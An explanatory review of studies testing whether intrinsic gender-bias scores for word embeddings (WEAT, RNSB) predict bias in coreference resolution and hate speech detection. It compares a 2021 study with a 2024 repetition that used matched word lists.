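The attribute lists contain gender words. WEAT 7 compares "male, man, boy, brother, he, him, his, son" with "female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers, daughter". WEAT 8 uses more family terms, such as "uncle" and "aunt". The original WEAT 6 used first names, such as "John", "Paul", "Amy" and "Joan". Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced these with the gender words of WEAT 7, because WinoBias contains no names and because the names alone could otherwise have caused a difference between WEAT 6 and the other tests.

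After this change, WEAT 6 and 7 share all their gender words, and WEAT 7 and 8 share seven of their eight arts words. Agreement among the three tests therefore adds only modest support for a conclusion. None of the lists contains an occupation from WinoBias, and Katô and Miyao later made this mismatch their main objection.

### Dataset balancing

The first way of changing bias, dataset balancing, alters the text before an embedding is trained on it. Dixon and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 for a system that detects abusive comments. According to slides for a 2023 talk by Ricardo Muñoz Sánchez, a co-author of Goldfarb-Tarrant, every training sentence with the word "gay" used it as an insult, so the system classified every comment containing the word as abusive. To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added sentences that use the word for a sexual orientation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues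 balanced their text by removing sentences instead.

They needed longer word lists, so they first merged the lists of the three WEAT tests and expanded them with the 100 nearest neighbours in a ready-made embedding. Then they deleted odd results by hand, which left between 200 and 400 words. They don't define "odd", but some cleaning was clearly necessary, because "girly" appeared among the male words when Katô and Miyao repeated the expansion.

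A program can use these lists to sort sentences. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if it combines a male word with a career, maths or science word, or a female word with a family or arts word, and anti-stereotypical if it combines them the other way round. The paper's examples are "She was a talented housekeeper" (pro-stereotypical) and "He was a talented housekeeper" (anti-stereotypical). Debiasing means removing some of the pro-stereotypical sentences and training a new embedding on the rest. Overbiasing means removing anti-stereotypical sentences instead.

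Suppose that "housekeeper" occurs with female words in 90 sentences and with male words in 10. Removing 80 of the 90 leaves 10 of each, and an embedding trained on the remaining text should place the word about equally close to both genders. Removing the 10 sentences with male words instead leaves "housekeeper" only with female words. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues always removed less than five percent of the text, so that a change in bias would not simply be due to having less text.

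### Attract-Repel

The second method, Attract-Repel, moves the vectors of a finished embedding. Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* to distinguish synonyms from antonyms, not to change bias. Opposites such as "vacant" and "occupied" occur in much the same contexts, so ordinary training gives them similar vectors. Attract-Repel takes lists of synonym and antonym pairs from a dictionary, then pulls the synonyms' vectors together and pushes the antonyms' vectors apart.

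It processes the pairs in batches. For a synonym pair x and y, it looks among the other vectors in the batch for t, the one closest to x, and u, the one closest to y. The cost of the pair is

attract cost = max(0, δ + x · t − x · y) + max(0, δ + y · u − x · y)

For vectors of length 1, the products are cosine similarities. The number δ is a margin: the cost is zero only if x and y are closer to each other than to any other word in the batch, by at least δ. For an antonym pair, t and u are the vectors furthest from x and y, and the signs change:

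repel cost = max(0, ε + x · y − x · t) + max(0, ε + x · y − y · u)

Here ε is a separate margin for antonyms. A third term, multiplied by a constant λ, grows with the distance each vector has moved from its original position, to preserve the rest of the word's meaning. The algorithm adjusts the vectors step by step to lower the sum of the three terms. Mrkšić and colleagues made five passes through the pairs, after which the vectors had almost stopped moving.

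Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced the dictionary with their gender lists. To debias the embeddings, they entered anti-stereotypical pairs such as "she" and "analyst" as synonyms, and pro-stereotypical pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms. To overbias them, they swapped the two lists. According to Katô and Miyao, the team used the settings that had worked best for Mrkšić and colleagues, with δ = 0.6, ε = 0, λ = 10⁻⁹, and 50 pairs of each kind per batch.

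In an invented example, "she" has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with "analyst", and the closest other word in the batch is "housekeeper", at 0.45. The first half of the attract cost is then 0.6 + 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.85. The algorithm can reduce this cost by moving "analyst" towards "she" and "housekeeper" away. For the antonym pair "she" and "housekeeper", the word furthest from "she" has a similarity of 0.05, so the first half of the repel cost is 0 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. It falls to zero once "housekeeper" is at least as far from "she" as every other word in the batch.

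These formulas do not stop the movement when "analyst" is equally close to "she" and "he", so the procedure can reverse the stereotype if it runs long enough. Because λ is so small, the original positions hold the vectors back very little. The main limit on their movement is the number of rounds, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues capped at five.

They wanted one method of each kind because both occur in practice. A large company with its own data can balance the text before training embeddings from scratch, while a small one may have to download an embedding and repair it. They left out hard debiasing because *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) had led them to expect that it would change WEAT without changing bias in applications. In that paper, Gonen and Goldberg had argued that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. They had found that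 stereotypically female words still clustered together after debiasing, and that a classifier could still tell from a debiased vector which gender people associate with the word. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues plotted the vectors to check that their own two methods do rearrange the clusters.

That expectation fits badly with the earlier WinoBias experiments, in which hard-debiased embeddings reduced the gap, in one case from 21.3 points to 7.9. But the test is fairer to WEAT because it excludes the methods that, by the researchers' reasoning, were most likely to break the link between the WEAT score and the task.

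### Precision gaps, recall gaps and a misplaced formula

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues computed the WinoBias gap separately for precision and recall. The two gaps differ when a system sometimes makes no link. Take 100 anti-stereotypical sentences with one correct link each. If a system gets 60 right, chooses the wrong occupation in 30 and makes no link in 10, its recall is 60% and its precision is 60 out of 90, or 66.7%. If it gets 80 of the pro-stereotypical versions right and 15 wrong, and makes no link in 5, its recall is 80% and its precision is 84.2%. The recall gap is then 20 points and the precision gap 17.5. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues regard missed links as the more harmful error in coreference, because the system fails to recognise, for example, that a farmer or a chief executive is a woman.

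They connect the two gaps with two existing definitions of fairness: equality of opportunity, which requires equal recall for both groups, and predictive parity, which requires equal precision. However, the formula for predictive parity in the appendix requires equal false positive rates, which is a different condition. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are correct, whereas the false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the system labels positive.

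A classifier can have the same false positive rate for two groups but very different precision. Suppose a hate speech detector is run on 1,000 tweets about men, of which 500 are hateful, and 1,000 about women, of which 100 are. In both groups, it catches 80% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, so the false positive rates are equal. But its precision is 89% for men (400 of 450 flagged tweets) and 47% for women (80 of 170).

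The main text and the results deal with precision, so the error seems to be in the formula in the appendix, not in the measurements. The error hardly matters for WinoBias, because the two versions of a sentence contain the same possible links, both right and wrong. In hate speech detection, the groups can contain different shares of hateful tweets, so a reader who takes the appendix literally would misread the precision results for that task.

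### What happened in coreference

With word2vec, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a significant, moderate positive correlation between WEAT and the WinoBias gap for both precision and recall. With fastText, they found no significant correlation under any conditions. When they plotted the points for both embedding methods together, there was no clear trend. Even so, coreference had the clearest relation of all the tasks they studied.

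They had expected this because WEAT and WinoBias both deal with gender and work. Moving female words closer to career words should help a system accept that "she" can be the physician. The word2vec results fit both this reasoning and the earlier experiments in which altering the embeddings changed the gap.

The strength of the relation is hard to judge because the paper describes the correlations in words and scatterplots, without giving coefficients. If "moderate" means an r of about 0.5, differences in WEAT accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the gap. Lower WEAT scores would then go with smaller gaps on average, but a developer could not use WEAT to tell whether a particular change to an embedding had reduced the coreference system's bias.

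The fastText finding is weaker evidence than it may seem because there were few embeddings. Katô and Miyao generated 45, which they say is more than twice the number of data points in the 2021 study, so that study would have had at most 22 per experiment. With 22 independent points, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.3, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about three times out of four. Splitting the points by modification method leaves about half as many and raises the threshold to about 0.6. The points were also not fully independent, because many came from the same embedding at successive stages of alteration. The experiment therefore makes a strong relation for fastText unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one.

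Using WEAT effect size may also have hidden part of the relation between WEAT and the coreference gap. Effect size doesn't change when all the associations grow or shrink by the same factor, and it cannot go much above 2. Attract-Repel can push two word lists so far apart that the effect size is near its maximum. Pushing them further would still change the vectors, and perhaps the coreference gap, but would barely change the effect size. Plotting the gap against the difference in mean association, before dividing by the standard deviation, would have shown whether this happened. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used effect size because debiasing studies normally report it, which was the right choice for a test of common practice.

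### The subword explanation for fastText

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attribute the difference between the two embedding methods to the way fastText builds its vectors. Word2vec trains separate vectors for "child" and "childish". FastText builds the vector for "childish" partly from shorter pieces such as "child", "ish" and "chi", which it also uses for every other word that contains them. If balancing removes sentences that contain "child", training changes the vectors of its pieces, which also changes the vectors of many words unrelated to family or gender. The same can happen with "she" and "sheriff", one of the male-dominated occupations in WinoBias, because "sheriff" begins with "she".

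The effect of removing sentences is therefore harder to predict in fastText. Lauscher and Glavaš found in 2019 that fastText picks up less bias from its training text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that it may be more resistant to bias and also more complicated to debias.

This explanation is reasonable for dataset balancing but works less well for Attract-Repel, which is applied after training, when fastText has already combined the pieces into one vector per word. Moving the vector for "child" then does not move the vector for "childish". If shared pieces were the whole explanation, altering fastText with Attract-Repel should have restored the correlation, but in coreference it did not. The hate speech results are also hard to explain this way, because the correlations there were stronger for fastText than for word2vec. Perhaps fastText vectors start out arranged in a way that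 makes WEAT a poorer guide to what the coreference system uses, but the experiment did not test this.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected the relation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias to be even less clear in contextual language models, because these models always split words into pieces. They added that more layers and settings are unlikely to help if the measures do not agree for simple embeddings. This prediction is based on two embedding methods, and the doubt about the subword explanation applies to it too.

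### Hate speech detection in English

The English hate speech experiments fed embeddings trained on 38 million words of tweets into a common type of neural text classifier. To compare performance by gender, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues labelled the test tweets by hand as targeting men, women or neither. They report a test set of ten thousand tweets, but Katô and Miyao, who used the same data, count 15,000, of which 1,837 target men, 1,594 target women and 11,569 are neutral. The gender gaps in performance thus depend on fewer than 3,500 tweets.

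Before any alteration, the two embedding methods produced opposite gender gaps in precision. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower. Recall was 6 points lower for tweets about men with both methods.

Across the altered embeddings, WEAT had no correlation with the precision gap. The combined plot for recall showed no trend either, because two opposite trends cancelled out. The recall gap rose with WEAT under Attract-Repel and fell with WEAT under dataset balancing. Both trends were moderate and appeared for both embedding methods. As a hypothetical example, suppose WEAT scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 go with gaps of 4, 6 and 8 points under Attract-Repel and 8, 6 and 4 points under dataset balancing. Pearson's r is then 1 for Attract-Repel, −1 for dataset balancing and 0 for all six pairs together.

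Opposite trends make WEAT a worse proxy for the recall gap than no trend would. Two embeddings with the same WEAT score can have different recall gaps, depending on the method used to reach that score, and a developer who lowers WEAT may widen or narrow the gap. The differences were small, though, as recall varied much less than precision.

A positive correlation can also mean different things in hate speech detection and coreference. In hate speech detection, the gap is performance on tweets about men minus performance on tweets about women. For recall it started at −6, meaning that the detector missed more hate speech against men. As long as the gap stays below zero, a positive correlation means that lowering WEAT makes the difference between the groups larger. On WinoBias the gap starts well above zero, so a positive correlation means that lowering WEAT shrinks the gap and the model relies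 less on stereotypes. WEAT 6 also measures the association between women and family life, which has no obvious connection with whether a classifier recognises an insult. The hate speech results are good evidence against using WEAT as a general measure of gender bias, but we can learn little from them about coreference.

### Spanish

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues included Spanish because most studies of bias had looked only at English, and because grammatical gender strongly affects embeddings. They did not use it for coreference, where grammatical gender makes the test trivial. Spanish speakers must say either "el secretario" or "la secretaria", so the secretary's gender is already marked. The pronoun then fits only one of the two people in a sentence if their genders differ, and fits both equally if their genders match, so a gender stereotype has no ambiguity to resolve in the first case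 and can't favour either person in the second.

Even WEAT needed new word lists for Spanish. An existing translation was very literal and kept names such as "Amy", which is rare in Spanish-speaking countries and sounds upper-class there. More seriously, nearly all its abstract nouns for both science and art, such as "ciencia" and "novela", are grammatically feminine. Words of the same grammatical gender have more similar vectors, so the test would have measured grammar along with stereotypes. The new lists balance grammatical gender by using words for people in both forms, such as "científico" and "científica". A second new test compares how close names common among migrants and other names are to pleasant and unpleasant words.

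For gender bias in Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation, and fastText gave a moderate negative correlation for precision. For bias against migrants, word2vec gave negative correlations for precision. The only positive correlation was for fastText with dataset balancing, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as a correlation for precision in one passage and for recall in a later, more detailed one.

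The Spanish evidence is weaker than the English evidence. There was only one WEAT test for each kind of bias, and the researchers had trouble spreading the bias scores evenly, so most points cluster in the middle of the plots. Spanish words have more forms, which makes it harder to find all the sentences to remove. The embedding used to find nearest neighbours was also trained mostly on formal writing, so the words it supplied suited tweets poorly. An experiment that barely changes the bias will find little correlation even if one exists.

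### A title broader than the coreference result

The title's "do not correlate" is too strong for coreference, because the correlation with word2vec was positive and significant. The abstract makes a weaker claim, that no reliable correlation "holds in all scenarios across tasks and languages", and the conclusion allows for positive correlations "only in very restricted settings". In the 2023 slides, Muñoz Sánchez describes the effect of debiasing embeddings on applications as unpredictable, which fits the results better than the title does.

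The broader claim is a response to the many papers at the time that reported a lower WEAT score as progress against bias in general, whatever the embedding, language or application. That practice is justified only if the correlation holds nearly everywhere. A few clear failures are enough to refute this, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found many. For English coreference with word2vec, however, the same paper contains moderate evidence in favour of WEAT.

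The paper's title also refers broadly to "intrinsic bias metrics", but the experiments used only WEAT, with one version of its score. The researchers chose WEAT because it was the most widely used. They thought it would be interesting to run the same test on an alternative by Ethayarajh and colleagues, which measures how far a word extends along a gender direction. Other intrinsic measures might do better or worse, and the choice of data also matters. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a different intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones. In the original experiment, the intrinsic and extrinsic measures used the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure was computed on WinoBias sentences instead, with the task unchanged, R squared fell to 0.025.

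*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still cites the 2021 comparison when explaining how an intrinsic score can change without changing a system's behaviour.

### The advice to test applications directly

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues see two options for developers. They can search for a combination of word lists, embedding method, task and debiasing method in which WEAT does predict bias, or they can build the application and test it. The researchers point out that testing the application need not be more work. Developers can know that WEAT predicts bias in a particular setting only after measuring the bias there many times. Using WEAT as a proxy saves work only after those measurements, and only if the setting stays the same.

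They therefore ask for more challenge sets like WinoBias, and for more ordinary test data with labels for the groups that people belong to, of which very little existed. They worry most that researchers who rely on WEAT may feel falsely secure about their progress.

They would keep WEAT for describing texts. A social scientist who wants to know how closely newspapers of some period associate women with family life can train an embedding on those newspapers and compute the score. The score doesn't have to predict any system's errors, because the researcher is studying the associations in the text itself. The close match between GloVe and the labour statistics suggests that embeddings can be informative for this purpose.

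*Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2024), the first author's doctoral thesis, also concludes that the most common measure of bias in a model's representations should not be used to predict bias in applications. But it recommends another intrinsic measure, based on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict gender from a model's representations. The thesis finds that this measure does predict bias in applications and remains reliable under different modelling choices.

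## The 2024 repetition with matched word lists

Katô and Miyao repeated the 2021 study's English coreference and hate speech experiments in 2024. They thought that WEAT and WinoBias had measured different gender biases in that study, and that this mismatch might explain the lack of correlation. When they computed WEAT on words taken from WinoBias, its correlation with the WinoBias gap was between 0.83 and 0.91.

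### Career words that are not occupations

None of the eight career words in WEAT 6, such as "salary" and "office", is among the 40 occupations that Zhao and colleagues put into WinoBias. The closest matches are "executive" with "CEO" and "management" with "manager". The maths, science and arts words of WEAT 7 and 8 match the occupations even less closely. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues nevertheless called WinoBias "as directly matched to the WEAT tests as it is possible to be", arguing that both use common career words.

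The two tests also differ in what they contrast. WEAT 6 compares career with family, whereas a WinoBias sentence compares two occupations, such as nurse and physician, which both involve salaries and offices. Altering an embedding so that "salary" and "office" are as close to female words as to male ones will probably lower the WEAT 6 score, but "nurse" may still be much closer to "she" than "physician" is. A coreference system can use that difference when it has to choose between the two.

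### Forty-five embeddings in each series

Katô and Miyao therefore took their target words from the WinoBias occupations and used "he" and "him" versus "she" and "her" as attribute words. This matched version of WEAT measures how close the occupations are to the pronouns that the coreference system has to link them to.

The 2024 repetition kept much of the earlier design, including word2vec and fastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the same two methods of changing bias, dataset balancing and Attract-Repel. But it set the strength of each change differently. For dataset balancing, it lowered bias by keeping each stereotypical sentence with a probability ranging from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and raised bias by doing the same with anti-stereotypical sentences. This produced 20 embeddings. For Attract-Repel, it combined two values for each of the two margins with three values of λ, the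 constant that holds vectors near their original positions. It used each of these 12 combinations once to lower bias and once to raise it, which produced another 24 embeddings. With the unaltered embedding, the total is 45.

They produced two such series for each embedding method. In one, they altered the embeddings with expanded versions of the WEAT 6, 7 and 8 word lists and measured the embeddings' bias with those three tests. In the other, they altered the embeddings with expanded WinoBias lists and measured bias with the WinoBias words. They trained 216 coreference systems, including ten on each unaltered embedding to see how much the gap varies by chance between training runs.

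### RNSB, a measure based on a classifier

Katô and Miyao also tried a second intrinsic measure, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), which comes from Sweeney and Najafian's *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*. Sweeney and Najafian objected that geometric measures such as WEAT have no direct relation to discrimination, and preferred to examine what a simple classifier does with the vectors.

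Their classifier is a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a word's vector and turns it into a probability. It first learns to tell positive words from negative ones. It then estimates, for each identity term k, such as a nationality, the probability f(k) that the term is a negative word. Dividing each probability by the total for all t terms gives shares that add up to 1, and RNSB measures how far these are from equal shares, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

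P(k) = f(k) ÷ sum of f over all t terms

RNSB = sum of P(k) × ln(t × P(k)) over all t terms

The result is zero if the classifier gives every term the same probability. For a set of nationalities, Sweeney and Najafian got 0.62 for GloVe, 0.19 for word2vec and 0.01 for ConceptNet, an embedding that combines several sources and that they describe as fairer.

RNSB can be applied to gender in occupations by training the classifier on male and female attribute words and running it on the occupations. In an invented example with two occupations, the classifier gives "carpenter" a probability of 0.2 of being female and "nurse" 0.8. The shares are then also 0.2 and 0.8, and RNSB is 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.8 × ln 1.6, or about 0.19. Swapping the two probabilities would give the same result, so the original score does not show which occupation is more associated with which gender. Katô and Miyao used an extended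 version and averaged it over ten training runs of the classifier.

They adapted their code from *WEFE*, a framework by Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez that ranks embeddings by several bias measures at once. In the rankings Badilla and colleagues published for gender bias in seven embeddings, WEAT effect size and RNSB agree only in part, with a Spearman's rho of about 0.61. Word2vec trained on Google News is the second most biased of the seven by effect size but only the fourth by RNSB. There is therefore no reason to expect both measures to predict coreference bias equally well.

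### Correlations with the WinoBias gap

The table gives Spearman's rho between each intrinsic measure and the WinoBias gap. Each range covers the gaps in precision, recall and F1 for both sentence types.

| Intrinsic measure | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT with WinoBias words | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| WEAT 6, 7 and 8 | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| RNSB with WinoBias words | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
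| RNSB with the words of WEAT 6, 7 and 8 | −0.11 to 0.11 | −0.21 to 0.00 |

With WinoBias words, every correlation has a p-value of 0.0002, probably the lowest the permutation test could return. None of the WEAT correlations is significant with the standard lists, where the lowest p-value is 0.13.

In the 2024 embeddings, WEAT correlates with coreference bias as well for fastText as for word2vec. The correlation is about 0.9, even though fastText still uses shared word pieces. This counts against the 2021 suggestion that those pieces obscure the relation. It also weakens the argument that newer language models must show an even less clear relation because they split words into pieces.

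RNSB predicts the WinoBias gap less well than WEAT does, although Sweeney and Najafian designed it to be closer to real applications. Katô and Miyao consider its correlations too unreliable for estimating the gap, because embeddings with similar RNSB values led to very different gaps.

### The 2021 correlation for word2vec did not recur

The 2024 results with the standard lists also disagree with the 2021 results. A mismatch of words can't fully explain this, because both studies measured bias with the same three tests. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a significant, moderate positive correlation for word2vec. Katô and Miyao found no such correlation with twice as many embeddings, although with 45 points a correlation of about 0.3 would have been significant.

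The two experiments differ in many details. Katô and Miyao used about 3.1 billion words of Wikipedia, roughly seven times as many as the earlier team, and converted them to lower case. They removed single sentences when balancing the text, whereas the earlier code apparently kept a whole paragraph on each line. They could remove all the stereotypical sentences, while the earlier team stopped before removing five percent of the text. They also used Spearman's rho instead of Pearson's r, which a few extreme embeddings can raise considerably.

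The size of the expanded word lists may matter more than any of this. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expanded the WEAT lists with 100 nearest neighbours, while Katô and Miyao used only 10, to keep out unsuitable words. Two of the words the 2021 paper uses to explain its method, "housekeeper" and "analyst", are WinoBias occupations. If the longer lists contained many such words, altering the embeddings in 2021 would have moved the occupation words along with the career words, so the WEAT score and the WinoBias gap would have changed together. Altering the embeddings with the shorter lists would have moved fewer occupation words.

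There is some evidence against this explanation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report in a footnote that they also debiased with the exact WEAT words, without neighbours, and saw similar but smaller trends. If the occupations in the longer lists had produced the whole correlation, it should have vanished in that test. The disagreement about word2vec remains unexplained and is a reason to be careful with any single result from this kind of experiment, including the 0.91.

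### Two sets of words changed at once

Katô and Miyao conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic measures have to measure the same bias, and they cite a similar result for pretrained language models by Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. Katô and Miyao's experiment supports a slightly different conclusion, because the words used to measure the embeddings and the words used to alter them both changed from the WEAT lists to the WinoBias words between the two series.

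| Embeddings altered with | WEAT with WinoBias words | WEAT 6, 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded WinoBias lists | 0.83 to 0.91 | not reported |
| Expanded WEAT lists | not reported | −0.22 to 0.11 |

The appendices describe the lists, the settings and the computing time in detail, but they don't fill either of the empty cells.

The result may depend on the words used for measuring. In that case, the embeddings altered with the WEAT lists did lead to coreference systems with different amounts of bias, but WEAT 6, 7 and 8 did not detect the differences. Computing WEAT with the WinoBias words on the same embeddings would then produce a high correlation. Katô and Miyao prefer this explanation, which would mean that the 2021 result came largely from choosing the wrong word lists.

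The other possibility is that altering words such as "geometry" and "wedding" hardly affected how the systems handled "carpenter" and "nurse". The gaps in that series would then differ mostly by chance from one training run to the next. That would explain why the standard lists failed to predict them, and no other intrinsic measure could do so either, even with well-matched words.

Computing the missing correlations for the empty cells would have required only a few more WEAT scores, because the embeddings and the trained coreference systems already existed. Training the 216 systems took about 270 hours of GPU time (1.25 hours each), while measuring WEAT took around two hours on ordinary processors.

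The distinction affects which embeddings WEAT can usefully assess in practice. If only the words used for measuring matter, a matched WEAT should be informative about embeddings that have been altered in many ways. But the high correlations may hold only for debiasing methods that act on the words in the test if the alteration matters as well.

There is another reason to expect a lower correlation elsewhere. In the series with the WinoBias lists, Attract-Repel changes nearly the same similarities that the matched WEAT adds up, so the score partly reflects how strongly Katô and Miyao had treated each embedding. Stronger treatment also moved the occupations further towards or away from the pronouns that the coreference system has to link to them. The experiment is good evidence that the effects of this kind of treatment carry over to coreference resolution, but weaker evidence that the score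 would help in choosing among embeddings that different organisations have trained on different texts, where nobody has deliberately changed the occupations.

The wide range of bias also raises the correlation. If half the embeddings were debiased and half overbiased, and every overbiased one had both a higher WEAT score and a larger gap than every debiased one, Spearman's rho for the whole set would be about 0.75 even if the order within each half were random. The observed values are higher, so in this case the score would also have to put the embeddings within each half in roughly the right order, but less reliably than 0.91 suggests. A developer comparing two debiased embeddings needs the order within that half to be right. Separate correlations for the debiased and overbiased embeddings would show how reliable the score is within each half.

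### Hate speech stays weak with matched words

Katô and Miyao also built matched lists for hate speech detection. They extracted characteristic words from the tweets and removed unsuitable ones by hand, ending up with eight words per list. There is one list each of male terms (such as "boy", "king" and "husband"), female terms, hateful words and harmless words.

The researchers predicted that the detector would flag more tweets about men when the embedding associated male terms more strongly with hateful words. It would then catch more of the real hate speech against men, raising recall for that group, but also flag more harmless tweets, lowering precision. The matched WEAT score should therefore correlate positively with the recall gap and negatively with the precision gap. The two effects should largely cancel out in F1.

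| Gap between tweets about men and women | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| Recall | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| F1 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The signs for precision and recall are as predicted, but only the 0.33 correlation is significant at the 5% level, and with several tests, one such result could easily be chance. Matching the word lists did not consistently strengthen the correlations. For fastText, the standard WEAT lists correlated slightly more strongly with the precision gap than the matched list did. Katô and Miyao ran the same experiment for racial bias, comparing tweets that a language model classified as white-sounding or African-American-sounding. Those correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.24, and none was significant, though the signs for precision and recall were again as predicted. A weak real effect is possible, but it would not help predict the bias of a particular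 detector.

Katô and Miyao attribute the difference to how much each task depends on single words. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the detector has to use the rest of the tweet, which comparisons of word vectors don't cover. In WinoBias, the system links a pronoun to an occupation, and WEAT measures how close pronouns and occupations are. This explanation is plausible, but Katô and Miyao list as a limitation that they could not show why the measures correlate for one task and not the other.

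The quality of the word lists is another possible explanation. WinoBias has a fixed set of occupations, each classed as stereotypically male or female according to labour statistics. The harmless words for hate speech detection include "long", "top", "national" and a dash. These may well be frequent in harmless tweets, but it is unclear what bias their distance from "husband" and "wife" would measure. It may not be possible to match the two measures as closely for a task without a natural word list.

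### The gap at a WEAT score of zero

Katô and Miyao found strong correlations, but they advise researchers and practitioners not to replace WinoBias with WEAT. When a word2vec embedding's matched WEAT score was zero, the coreference system still had an F1 gap of around 0.1 (10 points on the 100-point scale), so taking the zero to mean that the system was unbiased would have been a mistake.

One reason is that WEAT's effect size can be zero while individual words are still biased, as Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*. Suppose that "carpenter" and "nurse" both have an association of 0.2 with male terms, and "driver" and "secretary" have none. The male-typed jobs (carpenter and driver) and the female-typed jobs (nurse and secretary) both average 0.1, so the effect size is zero even though "carpenter" and "nurse"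 lean towards men. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but can't prove that there is none. They also note that the effect size is undefined when all the target words have the same association, because the standard deviation is then zero. This would happen if every occupation were perfectly neutral.

Looking at each word separately avoids the cancellation. But Schröder and colleagues showed that a single word's largest possible association depends on the attribute vectors, which differ between embeddings. An association of 0.2 may therefore be large in one embedding and modest in another.

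But cancellation probably does not explain most of the remaining 10 points, because the WinoBias gap is also an average over many occupations. A system that followed the vectors in the example would link "he" to "nurse" as readily as to "carpenter", so its pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical errors would largely cancel too.

The coreference training text is a more likely source of the gap. Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings but still trained every system on ordinary OntoNotes, which has its own gender associations. The first WinoBias experiments fit this explanation. A Type 1 gap of 7.9 points, close to the 10 points in the 2024 repetition, remained with debiased embeddings until Zhao and colleagues also balanced the training text.

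Since the WinoBias gap rises with the matched WEAT score, an embedding with a score below zero might eliminate the gap. It would have to associate nurses with men and carpenters with women just strongly enough to offset the bias the system learns from OntoNotes. The required strength would depend on the system and its training text, and a developer could find it only by measuring the gap. The same embedding could introduce the reverse bias in a different system.

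## Bias in sentences without gendered pronouns

WEAT and WinoBias both test how occupations relate to explicitly gendered words such as "she" and "brother". An embedding can also link two words that aren't explicitly gendered, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", because writers use both mostly to describe women. Debiasing that only moves words away from "he" and "she" may leave these links in place, and a coreference system may use them even in sentences without gendered words.

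### What remains after debiasing

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg measured how much gender bias remains in word2vec vectors after hard debiasing. They took the 500 words that leaned most strongly towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most strongly towards "she", and used a clustering algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the original vectors. In another experiment, a classifier trained on the debiased vectors of 1,000 words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

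Hard debiasing changes most words along only one direction out of 300, so most pairs of words stay about as similar as before. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg considered these remaining similarities the more serious problem. A program that sorts job applications could learn to give higher scores to words typical of men's CVs without using a word like "he".

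The clusters may partly preserve subject matter, though. The words that leaned most towards "she" include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those that leaned most towards "he" include "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm could separate childcare from sport without any trace of gender in the vectors. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues make a similar point in *Null It Out* (2020) about "chemist", which may have many formerly male-leaning neighbours simply because they are other scientific professions. The clustering results show that a system could recover the old leanings, but finding out whether it uses them requires testing it on a task.

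### Direct and indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues had already distinguished two kinds of bias in embeddings. Direct bias is a neutral word's association with the gender direction g. For a whole list of neutral words, it is the average size of that association:

direct bias = mean of |cos(w, g)| over all neutral words w

For 327 occupations in word2vec, this came to 0.08. Indirect bias is the part of the similarity between two neutral words that comes from gender. Their example is "receptionist", which is much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because texts associate both receptionists and softball with women. To measure it, one compares the similarity of two words before and after removing their gender parts:

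indirect bias = (cos(w, v) − cos(w′, v′)) ÷ cos(w, v)

Here w′ and v′ are the two vectors without their gender components. As a simplified example, let each vector have three components, the first of which is gender, with "receptionist" as (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "softball" as (0.6, 0.12, 0.79). Their cosine similarity is 0.456. It falls to 0.15 when the gender component is removed, so gender accounts for 67% of it. The real word2vec vectors for these two words gave the same percentage.

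This formula has a weakness as a test of debiasing. Hard debiasing sets the gender component of every neutral word to zero, so the indirect bias of every pair of such words is then zero, even if the words still cluster. Bolukbasi and colleagues' own example shows that associations can remain. Hard debiasing removed "receptionist" from the five occupations that lean most towards "softball" rather than "football", but "bookkeeper" stayed.

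### The SoWinoBias test

To find out whether such links affect coreference, Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, replaced "he" and "she" with the singular "they":

- The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful. (pro-stereotypical)
- The nurse liked the doctor because they were beautiful. (anti-stereotypical)

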